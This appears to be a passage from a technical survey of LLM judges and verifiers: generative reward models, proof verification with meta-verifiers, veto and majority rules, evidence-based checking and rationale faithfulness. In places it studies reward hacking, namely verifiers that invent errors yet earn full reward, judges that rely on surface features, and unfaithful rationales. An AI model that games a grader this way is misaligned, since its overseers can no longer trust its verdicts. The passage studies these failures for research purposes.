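J1 began listing criteria without being told to. DeepSeek-GRM, which researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University presented in April 2025, is designed to write them. Given a question and one or more candidate answers, it writes principles for judging answers to that question, critiques each candidate against them, and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

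Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, first tested whether principles help models that have no special training. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. GPT-4o gained nothing from writing its own (76.1% without, 75.9% with). The team then kept only those of GPT-4o's principles that had led to correct scores, and these raised Gemma to 68.0% and GPT-4o to 77.8%. The filter used the labels of the test questions, so the last two figures are an optimistic estimate of what good principles can do. They still suggest that a judge should learn which principles to write.

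Training has two stages, and the main model starts from Gemma-2-27B. In the first stage, the model learns from sampled principles, critiques and scores. The team discards samples that rank the wrong candidate first, along with questions that the sampling model gets right on every attempt. Some prompts include a hint naming the best candidate, because the models often failed to find it without help. Critiques written with these hints sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Mahan and colleagues' experiment with known winners had a similar problem.

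The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward is 1 if the best candidate alone gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one candidate, its score must match its label for the reward to be 1. Training is outcome-only because the reward does not depend directly on the principles or critiques.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and averaged accuracy over their benchmarks. The complete model scored 69.9%, and without the principles it fell to 67.5%. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1% to 68.7% even without the sampled critiques of the first stage.

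### Combining many samples

One set of principles may miss what matters about a question. DeepSeek-GRM therefore judges the same candidates *k* times, in shuffled order and with new principles each time, and adds up the scores:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here *S*ᵢⱼ is the score of candidate *i* in sample *j*. Suppose two candidates both score 7 in one sample. In two more samples, the first scores 8 and 6, and the second scores 7 and 5. Their totals are 21 and 19, which breaks the tie.

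Adding up the scores gives a poor critique the same weight as a good one. To filter out poor critiques, the team trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a set of principles and critiques leads to the correct ranking. The total includes only the half of the samples that this model rates highest. The best version of DeepSeek-GRM therefore depends on a discriminative verifier, which writes no rationale, to check its written critiques.

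| Average accuracy | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline LLM judge | 67.0% | 67.6% | – |
| Critique with a numeric score, Ankner and colleagues' design | 68.5% | 68.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM, adding scores | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, adding the best half | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first eight samples. It also looks larger when measured from a single random sample, which scores 67.9%, than from a single pass that always picks the most probable token, which scores 69.9%. Compared with the latter, 32 samples add 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter. The critique-plus-number design gained little from sampling because its numbers barely changed when its critiques did.

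The averages hide DeepSeek-GRM's weakness on PPE Correctness, where it scored 59.8% in one pass and 63.2% with 32 filtered samples. A discriminative verifier that the team trained from the same base model, on all the data it could use, scored 66.7%. The order was reversed on RMB, another broad collection of preference tests, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0% in one pass and the discriminative verifier scored 57.9%.

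### The same judge with and without reasoning

J1 and DeepSeek-GRM changed both the training and the writing, so their results don't show what the writing adds on its own. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tests this by switching reasoning on and off in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with reasoning and used less than twice the computation. Judges without reasoning were generally still less accurate, even with a rubric, a reference answer or several verdicts combined. Adding worked examples to the prompt brought modest gains and required more than eight times the computation.

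The benefit of reasoning may shrink as judges get better. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Without reasoning, the larger models are already more accurate than the smaller ones, which leaves less for reasoning to improve.

Older models that had no special reasoning mode gave a different result. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked four models to score answers from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. They also read each score in two ways. The mode is the single most likely score, which is what a user normally sees. The mean weights every possible score by its probability, as LLM-as-a-Verifier does. These are the RewardBench results for two of the judges, each scoring one answer at a time:

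| Judge | Explanation first? | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |

The mean score beat the mode (the most likely score) in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, tasks and prompts, mainly because the mode often ties. When Llama gave no explanation, its most likely scores were equal for 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 69% of those. On a finer scale from 1 to 99, the mode still tied on 24% of pairs.

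When Wang and colleagues used the mean of a judge's probability distribution over scores, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. They attribute this to sharpening, in which writing an explanation narrows the distribution. For example, a judge may at first spread its probability over 6, 7 and 8, but after writing that an answer is clear but incomplete, it may put nearly all of it on 7, which loses the information in the spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Across the four judges, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 points with the mode.

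This experiment used one short explanation per judgment, generated by always choosing the most probable token. GenRM restores some of the spread by averaging over many sampled rationales, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The problem also appeared in Prometheus-2-7B, the one model of the four trained specifically as a judge. When it scored RewardBench answers one at a time, its accuracy with the mean was 64.6% with an explanation and 75.2% without. But none of the four models had a reasoning mode like Qwen3's, so the two sets of results may still be compatible, since a few sentences of explanation can weaken a useful initial judgment while longer reasoning can find errors that the initial judgment misses.

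Whether reasoning helps also depends on the task. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose directly between two answers, explaining first raised its RewardBench accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%, using the mean of its judgment distribution. GPT-4o did better without an explanation, at 90.5% against 88.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that direct comparison demands more of a judge, so the small models needed the written reasoning more than they needed the spread of the distribution. GPT-4o also ranked several answers more accurately when it produced the ranking at once (69.9% on RM-Bench) than when it first wrote down its preference for every pair (62.4%).

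A pairwise judge's probabilities are useful even when its verdict changes with the order of the answers. If it gives the better answer a 90% chance in one order and 45% in the other, the two verdicts cancel out, but the average of 67.5% favours the better answer. When Llama-3.1-8B could also declare a tie, averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised its RewardBench accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

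Human raters disagree, so a judge that gives an answer a single score can misrepresent them. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges to reproduce the whole distribution of human ratings for an answer.

### Explaining after the score

A judge can also give its score first and explain it afterwards. Language models write from left to right, so the explanation can't change the score. This order keeps the full spread of probabilities over possible scores available, but the score won't reflect any error that the model notices only while writing the explanation.

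The explanation is also less informative than it looks because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it takes the chosen score as given and leaves out the scores the judge nearly chose. If a judge gives a 40% probability to a score of 7 and 35% to a score of 4, the explanation that follows will justify only the 7. They suggest generating several explanations, each for a different score, but did not try it.

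### Whole answers or single steps

A generative verifier can give one verdict on the whole solution or a separate verdict on each step. Step-by-step checking uses more detailed labels and can show where a solution went wrong. In mathematics, it has often outperformed whole-solution checking.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether this holds elsewhere. They trained four verifiers, one discriminative and one generative for whole answers, and one of each for steps. People labelled the steps in the mathematics data. The broader test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions in 14 fields such as law and medicine, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the training rationales for both generative verifiers, and the team kept those whose verdicts matched the labels.

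In mathematics, the results matched earlier work. Generative verifiers beat discriminative ones, and discriminative verifiers that checked steps beat those that checked the whole answer. Across the 14 fields, the two discriminative verifiers were about equal, and the generative verifier that checked steps was not competitive. The generative verifier that gave one verdict on the whole answer did best, with consistent gains in every field.

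Lee and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the length of the solutions. The step checker rejects a solution at the first step it considers wrong, so one false alarm is enough to reject a correct answer, and longer solutions offer more chances for one. If a verifier correctly accepts each good step 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a correct 10-step solution 82% of the time and a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time. The rule also rejects solutions in which the model makes an error, notices it and recovers, as reasoning models often do. GenRM also goes through solutions line by line, but it doesn't have to reject an answer because of one bad line.

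The training data makes the problem worse because automatic step labels contain mistakes, and the filter keeps a rationale only if all its step verdicts match those labels. Long rationales have more verdicts that can disagree, so the filter tends to remove them, and the verifier gets little training on the long solutions it must check at test time. Whole-answer labels avoid most of this because they need only an answer key. The study therefore compares step checking with automatic labels to whole-answer checking with reliable ones. Outside mathematics, most developers face the same choice because expert step labels are expensive.

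### Breadth and depth

In the March 2026 study that compared JudgeLRM and RM-R1 with Skywork-Reward, Zhang and colleagues argue that the kind of reasoning matters more than its length. A broad rationale compares two answers on many principles, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. To make broad training examples, the team sampled several rationales for each pair, merged their principles and dropped the rarest. A deep rationale first solves the problem, then uses that solution to judge the answers on a few principles, usually no more than three.

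The team trained all its models from Qwen3-8B-Base, using 9,000 examples for fine-tuning and 21,000 for reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. It divided the test pairs into preference tasks, where the better answer is a matter of taste, and correctness tasks such as mathematics and code.

| Training rationales | Preference, fine-tuned | Preference, after RL | Correctness, fine-tuned | Correctness, after RL |
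|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| Broad only | 69.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| Deep only | 65.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| Broad for preference, deep for correctness | 70.0% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 78.7% |

After fine-tuning, the broad style helped on preferences and hurt on correctness, while the deep style did the reverse. With reinforcement learning (RL in the table), the deep model caught up with the broad one on preferences, but the broad model stayed well behind even ordinary rationales on correctness. This is probably because a wrong answer can win on clarity, tone and completeness, and a long list of principles gives it more chances to win. Solving the problem first makes the error harder to overlook.

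The mixed model, Mix-GRM, performed best on both preference and correctness tasks. Although its reward did not explicitly favor breadth or depth, the model increasingly used broad rationales for preference tasks and deep ones for correctness tasks during reinforcement learning. It averaged 79.4% over the five benchmarks, compared with 76.9% for the same base model trained on ordinary rationales. The discriminative Skywork-Reward averaged 76.5%, nearly matching the model trained on ordinary rationales.

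### Training the rationale to help a numeric score

In all these generative judges, the final score or choice is itself a piece of text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, show that this can waste part of the rationale. Their July 2026 system, LatentRM, returns to Ankner and colleagues' idea of feeding a written critique to a numeric scorer. What is new is the reward for the critique. One model writes criteria, an evaluation of each candidate and a score out of 10. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first, reads all of this and produces its own numeric scores. The two models train together to maximize

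$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\theta}(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p_{\varphi}(y \mid x, z)\bigr]$$

where *x* is the question with its candidates, *z* is the rationale and *y* is the correct ranking. The letters θ and φ stand for the parameters of the writer and the scorer. The scorer learns to give the correct ranking a high probability, and the writer earns more for rationales that help it do so.

Suppose the writer produces two rationales for the same pair. With the first, the scorer gives the right answer a 90% chance of being better, and with the second, 60%. The rewards are the logs of these probabilities, about −0.11 and −0.51. Subtracting their average gives the first rationale an advantage of about 0.2 and the second about −0.2. A reward based only on whether the verdict is right would be the same for both, because both probabilities are above 50%.

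Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM and the models they compared it with on the same data, starting from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The table gives rank correlation on familiar data (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance) and accuracy on two unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Verifier | Familiar data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
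| Generative, before reinforcement learning | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Generative, after reinforcement learning | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Writer and scorer with separate training goals | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

As in Mahan and colleagues' experiments, the discriminative verifier did well on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data. Part of its disadvantage may come from receiving one candidate at a time, while the others receive all of them together. Reinforcement learning improved the generative verifier on RM-Bench but lowered its accuracy on PPE Correctness by 3.2 points, so rewarding correct rankings on one set of tasks can make a verifier worse on another.

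Adding a numeric scorer to the rationale brought the largest gain on PPE Correctness, about 8 points over the reinforcement-trained generative verifier. Training the two parts towards a single goal, as LatentRM does, added another 0.2 points on PPE Correctness and 1.1 on RM-Bench. Those differences are small for an experiment that the team ran only once. LatentRM did worse than the version with separate goals on safety questions in the familiar data, perhaps because general chat and mathematics made up 70% of its training set.

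Lee and colleagues also looked at cases where the writer's scores put the candidates in the wrong order. LatentRM's numeric scorer often still ranked them correctly, and more often than the scorer in the version with separate goals. The rationales in these cases contained evidence for the right answer that the written scores did not reflect.

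## Looking for errors and counterevidence

A single false step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so a proof verifier has a narrower job than a judge that weighs an answer's strengths against its weaknesses. The verifier looks for errors and accepts the proof only if it finds none. It can do this without a reference solution. But a proof it accepts may still be wrong, because the verifier may have missed a mistake.

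### Scoring a proof by its errors

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company DeepSeek that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Its verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and then scores the proof against a short built-in rubric. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or serious gap gets 0.

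For training data, the team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of them. The verifier trained with GRPO, and its reward depended on how close its score *s*′ came to the expert's score *s*:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

If the expert scored a proof 0, a verifier that also scores it 0 gets a reward of 1, and one that scores it 0.5 gets 0.5. The reward is zero unless the output includes a summary of issues and a score.

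This formula does not depend on whether the listed issues are real. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. If the verifier misses the division but gives 0 because it wrongly flags an inequality that the proof justifies, it still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues identified this weakness in their own first version. Outcome-only training has this problem in general, but it is particularly harmful here because the system later uses the list of issues to revise the proof.

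### Checking the list of errors

Their remedy is a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It decides whether each listed issue exists and whether the issues justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all its issues are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If every issue holds up, it gets 1, or 0.5 if the score doesn't follow from the issues or the wording is inaccurate. The rating then multiplies the verifier's reward:

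$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table shows how this works for a proof that the expert scored 0, assuming the format is correct.

| The verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fatal error, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists one real error and one invented error, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lists only an invented error, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
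| Finds nothing, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row reflects the meta-verifier's instructions, under which it must accept any analysis that reports no errors, even when the proof is obviously wrong. The meta-verifier is meant to catch invented errors, and the score reward deals with missed ones.

With the extra factor, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write what that model rates highly. The ratings also don't measure missed errors, since an analysis that misses every error can still get a 1.

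Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured the same problem against expert analyses. Mathematicians marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs, separating fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of them for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. The average drop across eleven models was 12.3 percentage points, so a sizeable share of correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

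Kong's team also trained a verifier with two different rewards. It caught 67.3% of flawed proofs in a held-out set when rewarded only for its verdict, and 72.1% when rewarded for agreeing with the expert analysis. It accepted about 66% of valid proofs either way. Rewarding good reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, which it did not do at DeepSeek, but the held-out set had only 94 proofs, so the difference is only a few proofs.

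### Labels without experts

Confirming an error that someone has already pointed out is easier than finding it in a long proof. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof, and several meta-verification passes assess each analysis that reports an issue. An analysis counts as valid if most passes confirm it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the label is 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

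In a hypothetical example, thirteen of sixteen analyses find no errors, three score the proof 0, and the rule requires at least two valid analyses. If the meta-verifier confirms two or three of the low scores, the proof is labeled 0. If it confirms one, the proof is left to an expert or dropped, and if it confirms none, the proof is labeled 1.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. Its weakness is that when every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof gets a label of 1 and the next verifier is trained on it as an example of a correct proof.

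In the finished system, one model writes the proofs and checks them. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. In every round, it keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and revises them using the reported issues. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. When a proof fell short, the system had usually identified real errors in it.

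### One veto or a majority

Requiring 64 clean checks means that one reported error is enough to reject the proof. Self-consistency and GenRM instead combine samples by taking the most common answer or an average. To see why the choice matters, suppose that each check catches a flawed proof 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a valid one 2% of the time, and that the checks are independent.

| Rule | Flawed proofs caught | Valid proofs passed |
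|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 98% |
| Majority of eight checks | 6% | nearly 100% |
| Veto by any of eight checks | 94% | 85% |
| Veto by any of 64 checks | nearly 100% | 27% |

Majority voting helps when most checks are right, but here typically only about two or three of eight checks find the error, so they are outvoted. Rejecting a proof whenever any check reports an error would preserve these rare discoveries, but it would also let every false alarm reject a valid proof. For a valid proof to pass 64 independent checks nine times out of ten, each check can raise a false alarm only about once in 600 attempts. A verifier that invents issues therefore could not be used for DeepSeek's acceptance test, which is a practical reason to train verifiers not to invent them.

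Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared the two rules on olympiad proofs. Adding more checks hardly changed the results under majority voting but kept improving them under the veto. They also found that a progressive method worked better than repeating the same check. It examines the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check reports an error. Three rounds use at most seven checks.

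On 1,000 human-graded solutions, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of valid proofs and caught about 66% of flawed ones (calculated from the paper's combined score). The progressive method accepted 85.0% and caught 81.6%. Huang's team then used the progressive method in a loop where Gemini 3 Pro wrote, checked and revised its own solutions to the 2025 IMO. The total mark was 13 out of 42 with no checking, 17 with twelve repeated checks and 22 with the progressive method. Those totals cover only six problems, and on one of them the mark fell from 6 to 4 with both kinds of checking.

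Cutting a proof into smaller pieces doesn't always help. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a model check every step separately and rejected a proof if any step failed. The proofs they accepted were more often correct, but the method rejected so many valid ones that overall accuracy fell. One likely reason their result differs from Huang's is that more verdicts bring more false alarms, as happened with the step checkers that Lee, Lee and colleagues trained. Huang's method makes at most seven checks in three rounds, or fifteen in the four rounds of the IMO experiment, and it stops dividing when the pieces get short.

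### False alarms

When a verifier rejects a proof that is marked valid in the answer key, either the verifier or the answer key may be wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand for four verifiers.

| Verifier | Cases reviewed | Serious error the original graders missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
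| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Most of the errors the small Qwen model reported were not real, but most of those the stronger models reported were, so the benchmark understates the stronger models' accuracy. However, the reviewers had also invented the method, and separating serious errors from minor ones depends on judgment.

Kong and colleagues reported a less favorable result for a strong model, GPT-5.5. It rejected 95 valid proofs in their collection, and in 94 of them it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Their experts had explicitly separated fatal errors from fixable ones, so the labels are less likely to be at fault. Together, the two reviews suggest that strong verifiers seldom report nonexistent errors but often exaggerate small ones.

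Training can make a verifier too strict. Kong's team added difficult proofs to their training set, most of them flawed. The verifier then caught 79.8% of flawed proofs, up from 72.1%, but it accepted only 56.8% of valid ones, down from 66.1%. To correct this, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples. After that, the verifier caught 77.0% of flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones.

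A stricter verifier may also be reacting to style. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on proofs that people had labelled correct or incorrect. On new competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They then tested the verifier on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Of the solutions it accepted, 63% were correct, up from 60%, a change within the noise. It accepted only 17% of the correct solutions, down from 67%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had learned to detect features such as missing justifications without getting better at the mathematics.

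They also showed that, on one proof benchmark, a rule that ignores the mathematics judged proofs correctly 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule rejects any proof if the problem contains the word "triangle" and otherwise accepts proofs that contain a row of three hyphens. This works because models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate their sections with hyphens.

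### Errors that every check misses

The calculation with eight checks assumed independence, but repeated checks by one model are far from independent. If each check has a 60% chance of catching the flaw in half of the flawed proofs and no chance in the other half, the average catch rate is still 30%. Eight checks with a veto would then catch 50% of flawed proofs instead of 94%, and further checks would add almost nothing.

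Real verifiers show the same pattern. Kong's final verifier caught 77.0% of flawed proofs with one check and 85.0% with eight, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight checks had been independent, the verifier would have caught almost every flawed proof but accepted only about 19% of valid ones. Because the checks are dependent, the veto catches fewer flawed proofs than it would with independent checks, but it also rejects far fewer valid ones.

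Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the theory. Each check removes the flawed candidates that are easiest to catch, so later checks face a growing share of errors that this verifier tends to miss. If there are errors it can never see, the reliability of the accepted candidates has a ceiling:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\,b}$$

Here *p* is the share of candidates that were correct before checking, and *b* is the share of flawed candidates that no check will catch. The formula assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct candidate. If half the candidates are correct and one flawed candidate in ten escapes every check, at most 91% of the accepted candidates are correct. If only one candidate in ten is correct, that maximum falls to 53%. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but the second case resembles using a verifier on very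 hard problems, where correct proofs are rare.

Mahdavi's team had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All the proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking the majority of five judgments didn't fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison. GPT-5 was considerably stronger than the model that wrote the proofs, so using a stronger verifier doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught.

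Errors in research mathematics are even harder to find. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. With GPT-5.4 mini, eight combined runs missed roughly 40% of the known errors and flagged several other passages per paper that matched none of them. Some of those passages may contain real errors that the papers' authors never disclosed.

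Changing how the verifier reads a proof can help more than repeating the same reading. In Barkallah's method, a model rewrites the proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and each module is then checked on its own. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma relied on the mistaken inference that all the set's nonzero elements must therefore have the same sign, although 1 and −2 meet the condition and have opposite signs. The rewritten proof placed the early result right beside this lemma, and the verifier caught the error.

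On 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, one run of this method found 66% of the errors that expert referees had reported, while direct checking by the same model found 54%, with about equal precision. With extra runs, the method found 71%, while the result for direct checking hardly changed. The collection contains only 24 errors, so the exact percentages could easily shift.

### Evidence from outside the model

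Han recommends making the checks less alike, for example by using another family of models or another source of evidence. For questions that require web research, a verifier can find such evidence by looking up each claim in a candidate answer.

*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks a question into sub-questions that a correct answer must satisfy. The verifier searches for evidence on each one and marks it as supported, not found or contradicted. A candidate answer's score is the share of sub-questions marked as supported, and the method selects the candidate with the highest score. The sub-questions work like a rubric that the model derives from the question itself and applies to every candidate.

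One question in a browsing benchmark asked about a 2023 article on an animated film. The article's author had supposedly received an architecture medal. The method marked the medal claim "not found" for the benchmark's answer, because no document showed that the author and the medallist were the same person. Human checkers then found that they were two people with the same name. The method exposed ten faulty entries among 200 questions in this way.

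With four candidates per question, FINEVERIFY raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 59.2% to 67.4%. Choosing the candidate in which the model expressed the most confidence gave 65.8%, and using a single overall verification score gave 64.7%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the method reached 76.9%, about the same as asking the model to combine its four answers into one (76.8%). The advantage grew with more candidates. On one benchmark, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one candidate to 70.0% with sixteen, while majority voting barely changed.

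The verifier rarely finds a contradiction. In a sample of wrong answers from both models, it marked only 6 of 143 sub-questions as contradicted and 44 as not found. The wrong answers satisfied the rest. A verifier that rejected only contradicted answers would therefore accept most wrong ones. When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as support, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the browsing benchmark fell from 60.5% to 50.5%. Giving it half credit made almost no difference (61.0%).

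Treating missing evidence as a mark against an answer therefore works for ranking candidates, because the right answer usually has more support than its rivals. But missing evidence does not show that an answer is false, since the search may have failed. Human reviewers found five sub-questions about correct answers that the verifier had marked as not found although the evidence was there. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark whose questions must have exactly one right answer or one complete set of answers, so it needs a stricter rule. A failed search counts neither for nor against a rival answer, and a question with an unresolved rival doesn't enter the benchmark.

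A verifier can also give missing evidence less influence without treating it as a failure. The verifier that Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, designed judges each criterion by assigning probabilities to "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown". It should support the judgment by citing a part of the candidate or, for code, the result of a public test. Each judgment then gets a weight:

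$$w = g\,(1 - u)\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log 3}\right)$$

The factor *g* is 1 if the judgment rests on cited evidence and 0 otherwise, *u* is the probability of "unknown", and *H* is the entropy of the three probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. A judgment of 90% satisfied, 5% violated and 5% unknown has a weight of about 0.61 with a citation and 0 without one. The value of *g* comes from the verifier's own output, so the rule depends on accurate citations.

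Tomihari and Ichikawa pass the reported violations to a model that tries to repair the candidate, and tell it to re-examine each violation and ignore any that have no support. The full system chose better answers than *LLM-as-a-Verifier* selection in 9 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The comparison covers the repairs and the citations together, so it doesn't show how much the citations contribute.

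### Tests and counterexamples for code

Programs allow stronger evidence because a verifier can run them. For example, a program that should print the largest number in a list might start its search from zero. It would work on most lists, but given −3 and −1 it would print 0 instead of −1. Anyone can run the program on that list and see the error without having to trust the verifier's explanation.

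*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) builds a verification task around such counterexamples. The verifier can write and run its own tests, but it never sees the official tests or the reference solution. It submits a verdict, a diagnosis and a short program that generates one input. The evaluation system checks that the input is legal and compares the candidate's output with that of the reference solution. This makes it much harder to earn credit for an invented error, because the candidate's output has to be wrong. A successful counterexample proves that the program is wrong, but the diagnosis may still be mistaken about why.

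A slightly wrong program still gives the right output for most legal inputs, so inputs that expose its errors are hard to find by chance. The verifier in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) therefore runs code as it searches for inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. It selected better programs than random inputs or ordinary model-written tests did. If a problem has only one correct output for each input, a disagreement proves that at least one candidate is wrong, even when the correct output is unknown. This method can't reveal an error that all the candidates share.

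Failing one test is stronger evidence than passing all of them, because the tests may omit the input that would expose an error. Tests can also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) had AI agents write programs that check solutions to a task. In all 36 configurations, these programs were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections examined came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, often because the agent had added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Many of the agents' trial runs didn't reveal this because they used only solutions that met the extra requirement. Running a check gives a repeatable result, so a mistaken check will reject the same valid solution every time.

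The major AI proofs of late 2026 come with versions that a computer has checked line by line. These checks are mathematics' form of executable evidence, and they settle whether a proof is correct wherever a formal statement of the theorem exists.

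## Whether the rationale supports the verdict

A judge can reach the right verdict and still give an unsound or unfaithful rationale. A rationale is unsound if its claims are false or don't support the verdict, and unfaithful if the reasons it states aren't what produced the verdict.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example of an unsound rationale. A user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and some advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly picks the first answer, but the only reason it gives is that a bulleted list is easier to scan. This rationale may well be faithful, since the layout could have determined the judge's choice.

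A rationale can also be sound but unfaithful. Suppose a judge prefers an answer because a label attributes it to an expert, but justifies the choice by pointing out a real calculation error in the other answer. The judge might have chosen differently if the labels had been swapped. A reader can check soundness by comparing the rationale with the answers, but checking faithfulness takes an experiment. Papers use these terms differently. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges of reasoning, uses "faithfulness" for whether reasoning supports its answer, which is what soundness means here.

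### Why rewarding the verdict secures neither

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, write out what outcome-only training rewards. A judge's average reward is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(v^{*} \mid x)\bigr]$$

where *x* is the question with its two answers, *v*\* is the right verdict and π is the probability that the judge gives it. The rationale doesn't appear in the formula, so a judge that finds the decisive errors earns no more than an equally accurate one that counts bullet points.

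Training can still favour good reasoning indirectly when reasoning makes the verdict more accurate, as it usually does on hard mathematics problems. In preference data, though, the better answer is often also longer or tidier, so a judge can get most of the reward by relying on such features without checking the answers. The reward also gives the judge no incentive to report the features it used.

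### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

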